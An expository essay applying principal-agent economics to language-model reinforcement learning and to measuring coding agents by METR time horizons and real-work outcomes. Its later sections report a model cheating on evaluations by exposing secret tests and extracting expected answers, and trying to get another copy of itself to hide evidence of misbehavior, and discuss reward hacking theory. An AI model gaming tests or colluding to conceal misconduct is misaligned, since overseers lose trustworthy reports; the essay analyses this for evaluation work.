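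The analogy also applies to how much to subtract. The graduate's test was noisy, so for each point the contract deducted only half of what a perfect test would have justified. A group average is noisy too. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time, the average of 16 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) therefore recommends shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a more stable one, such as an average over many problems. In its experiments, shrinkage reduced the variance of the update more than other common baselines did.

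But a baseline that predicts the score well isn't always the one that makes the update least noisy. To see why, take a model with a single parameter θ that solves a problem with probability p, where θ = log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the log probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. Multiplying by the advantage gives the update from one attempt:

(1 − b)(1 − p) after a success, and bp after a failure

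The average update is p(1 − p) whatever the baseline. Its variance is

p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)²

| Pass rate p | Baseline b | Update after a success | Update after a failure | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | p = 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 1 − p = 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | p = 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.047 |
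| 0.75 | 1 − p = 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |

Subtracting the pass rate, p, reduces the variance only if p is below 2/3. It more than halves the variance when p is 0.25 but quadruples it when p is 0.75. A baseline of 1 − p removes the variance completely, because a success and a failure then lead to the same update.

The contract analogy fails here because an employer wants to steady the pay itself, whereas a developer wants to steady the score multiplied by the slope. The slope is steep for rare results, so when the model usually succeeds, a failure moves θ a long way. A baseline of 0.75 also gives that failure a large negative advantage.

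*The Optimal Token Baseline* derives the general rule. The baseline with the least variance is a weighted average of the scores, in which each answer's weight is the squared length of its slope vector. In the one-parameter model, this weighted average is

p(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²) = 1 − p

A real model can't reach zero variance this way. It can be right or wrong in many ways, each of which pushes billions of parameters in a different direction, and one number per problem can't cancel all of that variation. A developer also shouldn't simply replace the group average with 1 − p, since the slopes in a large model needn't follow the pattern of the example. Weighting by the actual slopes seems to help. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports less noise relative to signal, and higher accuracy, than with standard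 baselines. The plain average remains popular because it is easy to compute and usually removes much of the noise.

### Choosing problems by pass rate

If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them about correctness. For a group of G answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers, this is almost certain at a pass rate of 50%, but the chance falls to 56% at a pass rate of 5% and to 15% at 1%. The developer still pays for the computing that produced the useless groups. She can save some of that money by using the pass rate to choose problems, much as the owner used the manager's test result to choose which contracts to offer him.

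In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times during training. They kept a problem only if the model's pass rate fell within a chosen range, and continued until they had filled a batch of 16. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Problems kept | Average score |
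|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those it always failed | 24.9 |
| All except those it always solved | 24.2 |
| All except both of these | 28.1 |
| Pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Pass rate from 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

The fourth row's published average is 27.3, but its five scores average 28.1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only problems with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8.

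The second and third rows are puzzling because problems that the model always fails or always solves contribute almost nothing to the update, so replacing either group with other problems shouldn't do harm. Chance may be part of the explanation. The small model's AIME scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which implies a test of about 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.7 points to the five-test average. The advantage of the middle ranges over no filter is larger and appears in both models, but the differences among those ranges are too small to show which is best.

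Bae and colleagues support their method with a theorem that seems to be wrong. They measure how far the starting model is from the ideal one, given a penalty of weight h for moving away from the start, and claim that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2h²). The distance is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/h)) − p/h

With h = 1 and p = 0.5, the distance is 0.120, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.125. With DeepSeek's much smaller penalty weight of 0.001, the distance would be 749 at a pass rate of 0.25 and 499 at 0.5, which would favor harder problems. The one-parameter model gives a simpler reason to prefer problems of medium difficulty, because its average update, p(1 − p), is largest when p is 0.5.

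GRPO weakens this preference by dividing by the standard deviation. With large groups, the average update in the one-parameter model becomes √(p(1 − p)). A problem the model solves half the time then moves the model 2.3 times as far as one it solves 5% of the time, instead of 5.3 times.

Other experiments also indicate that problems far too hard for the model waste training effort. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on easy and medium problems alone beat training on the full set. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced problems with harder ones as the model mastered them. With 13,100 problems per pass through the data, this method outperformed training on 100,000 chosen at random. It only matched two simpler rules that used 100,000 problems and left out the easier ones,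 so its main benefit at that size was needing fewer problems.

### The cost of knowing the pass rate

The model has to attempt a problem before anyone can know the problem's pass rate. Bae and colleagues found that training on problems in the narrowest range of pass rates, from 0.4 to 0.6, took fewer than half as many updates to overtake ordinary GRPO. But the model had to attempt so many problems to fill each batch that training could take longer overall.

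A developer can instead measure pass rates once, before training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) did this and kept problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. The measurements go out of date as the model improves, so the project filtered the remaining problems again with partly trained versions of the model. When Bae and colleagues measured difficulty only before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored between 26.3 and 28.4, depending on which model they measured with and how they used the results.

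Relying on attempts from earlier in training has the same weakness. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first selected problems by their history and then checked them against the current model. Most of those that failed the check had become too easy.

A pass rate goes out of date because it combines the model's ability, which changes quickly, with the problem's difficulty, which hardly changes. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, estimate the two separately:

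log(p/(1 − p)) = z · θ − d

θ is a list of 32 estimated skills, z is how much the problem draws on each skill, and d is the problem's difficulty. The training set had 150,000 problems and each step used 256, so each problem came up on average once in nearly 600 steps. With the separate estimates, success on some algebra problems also raises the predicted pass rate on algebra problems that the model hasn't tried recently.

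In a test on one training run, the predictions had a Brier score of 0.118, where lower is better. The score rose to 0.142 when ability and difficulty had to change at the same speed. Making eight fresh attempts at every problem gave a better score, 0.073, but took 42.8 hours on a specialized chip, compared with 0.06 hours for the separate estimates.

Duncun and colleagues also show that choosing problems can backfire when every attempt counts toward the same budget. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for models with 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

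| How the developer spends the attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, on randomly chosen problems | 37.0 | 12.9 |
| On problems that a trained predictor selects | 35.0 | 13.4 |
| Mostly on uncertain problems, after test attempts | 42.7 | 12.3 |
| Mostly on uncertain problems, using the separate estimates | 45.5 | 14.1 |

Llama failed most of the test attempts, so they provided little information for the part of the budget they used. These results come from one team's preprint and very small models, so they are limited evidence that this particular method is best. They are better evidence that the resources used for measurement matter.

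Choosing by pass rate also leaves open what to do about problems the model never solves. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) shows in theory how much computing a developer can save by concentrating on problems the model still gets wrong. Let C describe how hard it is to get a correct line of reasoning from the starting model, ε the target error rate, and d the complexity of what the model has to learn. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the computing needed falls from order dC/ε to order dC + d/ε. With C at 100 and ε at 1%, it falls from 10,000d to 200d. But the method drops problems far beyond the starting model's ability.

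A developer can find some of those problems by giving the model more attempts, since it may fail once on a problem it can sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sorts problems by whether the model solves them at least once in many attempts, and trains it on those near the limit of its ability. Results with many attempts per problem improved more consistently after this training than after ordinary training. This suggests that training on well-chosen problems can extend the range of problems a model sometimes solves, as well as make it more reliable on those it could already solve.

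### Rewarding the steps

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps of a long solution led to it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that GRPO then gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the model makes one mistake in ten steps, training makes all ten less likely. The alternative is to score each step, usually with a second model called a process reward model. GRPO then gives each token, as its advantage, the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow.

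A step score is an action signal, like the log of the salesman's calls. Paying the salesman based on his log reduced the economic rent the owner had to give him. A model in training earns no rent, so step rewards need a different justification, such as better information about which step to change.

The benefit of scoring each step can be large. In an extension of the one-parameter model, a solution has ten steps, each with its own parameter and a 90% chance of being correct. The answer is correct only if every step is, which happens 35% of the time. In the failed solutions, 85% of the steps are still correct, but a reward based only on the answer gives them the same score as the mistakes. Without a baseline, a developer using this reward needs about 17 times as many solutions to estimate each step's update as accurately as she could with perfect step scores.

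Mistakes in the step scores quickly reduce this advantage. If the grader misjudges 9% of steps, step rewards are no better than answer rewards in this example. For a solution with 30 such steps, which succeeds only 4% of the time, step rewards remain better until the grader misjudges about 30% of steps. Step rewards should therefore help most with long tasks that the model rarely completes. These figures are not published results, and they assume that the grader's errors are random. If the grader regularly approves one kind of bad step, training will make that kind of step more common.

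Researchers compared the two approaches before models wrote today's long solutions. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues did so with math word problems in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues with harder problems in 2023. Around the same time, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued for judging the process. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, pointed out that outcomes are hard or impossible to observe for work such as long-range forecasting, and that a system trained on them may learn to game the measure. It also expected developers to favor outcomes, because training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure.

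For problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek chose to reward outcomes. It tried a process reward model and found three difficulties. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. A model trained on a grader model's scores also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader to fix this takes substantial resources. DeepSeek concluded that the benefit during training was small compared with the extra computing, though it gave no figures in its account of the attempt. It added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

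The practical obstacles have also differed from those facing an employer who keeps a log. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) notes that labeled steps are expensive and that most freely available process reward models were limited to inputs of about 4,000 tokens, while the solutions could run to 32,000. PRIME, a method described in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), avoids the labels by training a step grader using only whether final answers were correct. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) accepts a different compromise, letting the grader mark some correct steps near a mistake as wrong because finding the exact error is harder.

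Step scores can also help people choose or improve answers after training, but the evidence on this use is mixed. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate process reward models gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, little or no benefit, and could do worse than taking the most common answer. When DeepSeek-R1 judged 64 of its own solutions to one hard problem, it approved 39, of which only 10 were correct. By contrast, *PRISM* (2026) used step scores to revise a set of solutions and got strong results even when few were correct at the start. Its grader was also a prompted version of the model that wrote the solutions. The two findings are compatible, because a grader that is poor at judging whether a finished solution is correct may still be useful for deciding which part to rewrite. Neither finding establishes whether step scores make better training rewards.

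Answer rewards are the sensible starting point for the owner's bookkeeping problems because checking a total takes almost no effort. She would have more reason to use step scores if the model almost never reached a correct total, or if the task had no answer she could check.

### Scores for the whole model

The owner might prefer to reward the model for general ability, for example by giving it a bookkeeping exam and using its score as the reward for each answer it writes to a training problem. All 16 answers in a group then receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero. If she removes the baseline, the updates are only noise, because a constant reward, like a baseline, adds nothing to the average update. Paying for a test result likewise had no effect on the graduate's effort.

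The exam becomes more informative if she gives it after each update, because the score then depends on what the model learned. But one update in DeepSeek's training used at least 512 answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. A one-point rise on the exam doesn't identify which answers the model should repeat, let alone which steps within them. Scoring each answer separately gives her at least 512 results instead of one, and each result applies to a particular answer.

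An exam score is much better suited to choosing between trained versions of a model, because the owner only needs to know which version is better, not why. Suppose she trains ten versions, and their true abilities and the exam's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest score will on average be 2.2 points better than a typical one. Choosing the highest scorer from 100 versions would raise this only to 3.5 points, so selection soon becomes an expensive way to improve a model.

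The winner's score will also overstate its ability. With ten versions, the highest score will be about 4.4 points above the average, twice the true gain, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. The owner should discount the lead by half, just as employers gave a weight of one half to the graduate's first year of output. Testing the winner again on new questions would give her an unbiased estimate. She would also have to watch for versions that have learned to game the exam, since picking the highest scorer favors them whether or not she trains on it.

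DeepSeek similarly used AIME scores to choose which base model to train. Its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, so it moved to models with between 32 billion and 671 billion parameters, which improved substantially. The scores justified the switch but couldn't explain why the smaller models had failed. DeepSeek found part of the explanation by reading those models' answers, which became repetitive as they grew longer. Size alone hadn't ruled out improvement, since DeepSeek later trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialized in mathematics, that reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a version of the same model trained to follow instructions.

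## Judging coding systems by test scores or by results in use

The owner's programmers have asked for a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself. Several companies sell coding agents and publish their scores on standard tests. The owner could choose by those scores, which are ability signals, or by how much work her programmers finish with each agent, which is an outcome signal. The outcome also depends on the people who instruct the agent and check its work.

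### Estimating a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, converts test results into a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the system would have a 50% chance of completing. The system itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. Researchers estimate the rest. The system attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success, p, which METR (2026) explains in a post on its modeling choices:

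log(p/(1 − p)) = b(log h − log t)

When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon for any other success rate is

h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and the 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours. These success rates are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

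The estimate becomes less reliable when a system can do most of the tasks. In March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours.

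Better results can even lower a system's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 to show success on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Contractors also lack an employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task in the suite might take an experienced employee much less time.

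*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that the exponential growth in horizons follows almost automatically from the curve, because each extra task solved multiplies h. The curve does turn steady gains in accuracy into exponential gains in hours, but it doesn't make new systems solve more tasks, so the trend is still evidence of progress on this kind of test.

### When a system cheats on the test

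A horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

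| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts removes all the data from several long tasks, which were the most informative. Counting them as successes measures the ability to pass the test by any means, which is of little use to someone who needs a working program.

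The ability signals in the contract models had the advantage that the agent couldn't affect them. This score, however, depends partly on what the model does when it finds a shortcut, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can change how often it takes one. The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful of the three for the owner, since a program that passes its tests without doing the job is a failure for her. But it doesn't predict how often the model would cheat on her own work.

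Faulty tests can also reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the expected solution is more likely to pass a faulty test than one that writes an equally good but different solution. A very high score on such a set may therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

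### From test tasks to real work

METR has since lengthened its suite, in an update that came out in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

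OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its own researchers' agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures can also mislead, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if staff started handing over harder work, and overstates it if they learned to avoid giving the agents tasks they do badly.

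Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field might do a METR task up to ten times as fast as the skilled programmer whose time sets its official length. Dividing by ten would leave a gap of three or four times. His benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general index of ability, which adds error. I think he is right that a horizon in hours is a poor guide to work inside a company, but that his multiples exaggerate the problem.

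The rest of the gap may come from how METR's tasks differ from ordinary work and from where AI progress has recently accelerated. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on correct answers.

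For its update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general ability.

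### The time people spend

Even a success rate on real tasks doesn't show whether an agent saves time. Suppose a job would take a programmer t hours. She spends s hours instructing the agent and checking its work, it succeeds with probability p, and she does the whole job herself if it fails. Her expected time is

s + (1 − p)t

so the agent saves time only if s is less than pt. With OpenAI's success rate of 46% and a three-hour job, the limit is about 1 hour 23 minutes. If she spends half an hour on instructions and checks, she saves 29% of her time. If she spends two hours, the job takes 21% longer than it would without the agent. A benchmark that a computer scores leaves s out altogether.

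Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR found a slowdown like this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools. The programmers had expected the tools to cut the time by 24%, and afterward still believed they had cut it by 20%.

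Today's systems are far more capable than the ones in that trial, so the 19% figure can't be used to predict their effects. The mistaken beliefs remain a reason for caution, because many claims about coding agents rely on what users say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's 11-week study of the AI company Anthropic. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Meanwhile, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

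Those two numbers measure different things, and both could be accurate. A company whose staff write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. The 1.9 comes from tests that are easy to score, so it isn't a pure outcome either, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

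A large gain in coding can also lead to a much smaller gain in use. An MIT Sloan article from September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity*, describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. An employer who counted lines of code would therefore rate AI much more highly than one who counted users. Downloads can understate the benefit, though, because better programs may compete for the same users.

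### A precise measure of the wrong work

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives an economic theory of what happens when a measure captures only part of a job. In the theory, an agent divides effort among several tasks. If the principal rewards the tasks she can measure, the agent may neglect the others.

Suppose one of the owner's programmers does two kinds of work. Effort e₁ makes the current program pass its tests, and effort e₂ keeps the code easy to change later. The owner values them at e₁ + 2e₂. They cost the programmer (e₁² + e₂²)/2, and his risk aversion R is 1. She pays him a commission β on a measure

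P = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + ε

where m₁ and m₂ show how strongly the measure responds to each kind of work, and ε has variance σ². He chooses e₁ = βm₁ and e₂ = βm₂. Following the same steps as for the salesman, the best commission is

β = (m₁ + 2m₂)/(m₁² + m₂² + σ²)

and the surplus is

(m₁ + 2m₂)²/(2(m₁² + m₂² + σ²))

The owner can count passed tests without error (σ² = 0), but the count responds only to the first kind of work (m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0). She can instead ask a senior engineer to review the code a year later. The review responds to both kinds of work in the right proportions (m₁ = 1, m₂ = 2), but it is noisy (σ² = 5).

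| What she pays for | Commission | Effort on tests | Effort on upkeep | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.56 on tests, 0.44 on the review | 1 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Effort itself, if she could see it | None needed | 1 | 2 | 2.50 |

The exact measure produces less than half the surplus of the noisy review, because it gives the programmer no reason to do the more valuable work. The review remains better until its variance reaches 20.

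George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) attributes the loss to a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure most and those that create the most value. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) call a match between the two congruity and distinguish it from precision. They show that adding a measure can improve the mix of effort as well as reduce risk, which is why paying for both measures does best in the table.

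In this example, rewarding tests doesn't reduce the programmer's work on upkeep, since he would do none without a reward. Holmström and Milgrom also consider agents who will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat salary and don't much mind how they divide it. If the programmer works 40 hours a week and will split them as the owner asks, even a small commission on passed tests could shift all 40 hours to tests. The owner would then do better paying no commission.

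Having several tasks doesn't by itself cause this distortion, which comes from missing or misleading measures. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies a risk-neutral agent with a separate unbiased measure for every task. If multiplying all his efforts by ρ multiplies his costs by ρᵏ, the best linear contract pays him 1/k of each task's value, and he divides his effort among the tasks in the right proportions.

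Unlike the salesman's risk premium, this loss from incentives also occurs when training a model. Even if R is zero, an owner who rewards passed tests gets a surplus of only 0.5 out of a possible 2.5.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

The machine version of this problem is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developer wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to prove that it is unavoidable for any system optimized with a limited evaluation.

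In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them. The developer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each covered dimension with a weight of rᵢ. They assume that the system behaves as if it had partly absorbed the developer's goals, with these weights:

φrᵢ + (1 − φ)wᵢ for a covered dimension, and (1 − φ)wᵢ for any other

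Here φ is the share of the system's behavior that follows the evaluation. If the developer values two dimensions equally (w₁ = w₂ = 1), the evaluation covers only the first (r₁ = 0.5), and φ = 0.5, the effective weights are 0.75 and 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the system puts 69% of its effort into the covered dimension instead of 50%, and the developer loses 1.9% of the possible value.

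The central proof, that such a system gives too little effort to the uncovered dimensions, is sound within this model. But the model assumes more than the axioms that Wang and Huang say are enough for the result. Their axiom on evaluation requires only that an evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality, and they say they don't restrict its form. A single score equal to the developer's true total value would satisfy that axiom and cause no distortion. Wang and Huang object that a single score controls only one direction, but here that is the direction the developer wants. The result therefore applies to evaluations that omit or misweight some part of quality, which an evaluation with fewer dimensions doesn't necessarily do.

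The method for predicting distortions contains an error. It divides each dimension's effective weight by the developer's weight and predicts that the dimension will get too little effort if the ratio is below 1. In the example, the covered dimension has a ratio of 0.75 but gets too much effort. With a fixed budget, a dimension gains effort when its ratio is high compared with the others, so comparing the ratio with 1 can give the wrong prediction. A developer who relied on the method could monitor the wrong dimensions.

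If every tool an agent can use adds a dimension, and so does every pair of tools, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then fall from 91% coverage to 10%. This arithmetic is correct. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion must also grow, but they cite a relationship that their main proof doesn't establish. The table shows the developer's loss in a version of the model with many equally important dimensions, where φ is still 0.5 and the reward weight is 1 at full coverage.

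| Share of dimensions covered | Loss if each covered dimension keeps the same reward | Loss if the same total reward goes to fewer dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the loss eventually shrinks because the evaluation affects so little of the system's behavior. The warning about tools is reasonable if developers concentrate a strong reward on a few checks, but that is an extra assumption. Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools, but don't report doing so. They also claim that better coverage and better-absorbed goals reinforce each other, but they give an intuition for this rather than a proof.

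The model is also a poor fit for outright cheating, because it requires every dimension to be valuable to the developer, and extracting a hidden answer has no value to her. The paper's example of models that write too much raises the same problem, because extra length can have no value or negative value. The two-task model can represent such behavior by giving an action a positive effect on the measure and no effect on value.

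Wang and Huang label their two most alarming ideas as conjectures: that above some level of capability, a system will start using its resources to make the evaluation itself less effective, and that the developer may then be worse off with a more capable system. They say a full proof needs a condition they haven't verified in general. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior, which resembles the first conjecture. The report doesn't show that such behavior begins at a threshold, or that it arises for the reason Wang and Huang suggest.

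### Matching the measure to the decision

If the owner only wants to compare two agents, test scores are a good start. Both agents can attempt the same tasks under the same rules, and an error in the estimate of how long a task takes a human affects both agents' time horizons. She should therefore trust the ranking more than the number of hours. She should also prefer private tasks and count cheating as failure, since either choice could change the ranking.

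To predict how an agent will do on her own invoicing software, she needs tasks from that software. OpenAI's range from 79% to 25% shows how far individual results can be from the average. She could take 50 finished jobs of one kind, check that their tests accept more than one good solution, and have the agent redo them. If it succeeded on about half, the standard error would be 7 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell a reliable agent from a poor one but not to tell two good ones apart.

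To decide whether to use an agent at all, she needs an outcome measure that includes her programmers' time. She could have them list their upcoming jobs, and then she could choose at random which ones they may do with the agent. Because they would write the list first, they couldn't save the easy jobs for the agent. METR's data imply that the logarithm of the time different skilled people take for the same task has a standard deviation of about 0.78. With that much variation, she would need about 380 jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving, and more if the jobs differ in length and she can't adjust for it.

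A small firm may not have that many jobs in a year. It could instead record how long programmers spend on instructions and checks, then use that time and the agent's success rate on past jobs in the formula s + (1 − p)t to get a rough answer. Neither method counts the extra time needed later when code works now but is hard to change, so the owner would also need to track how long repairs take.
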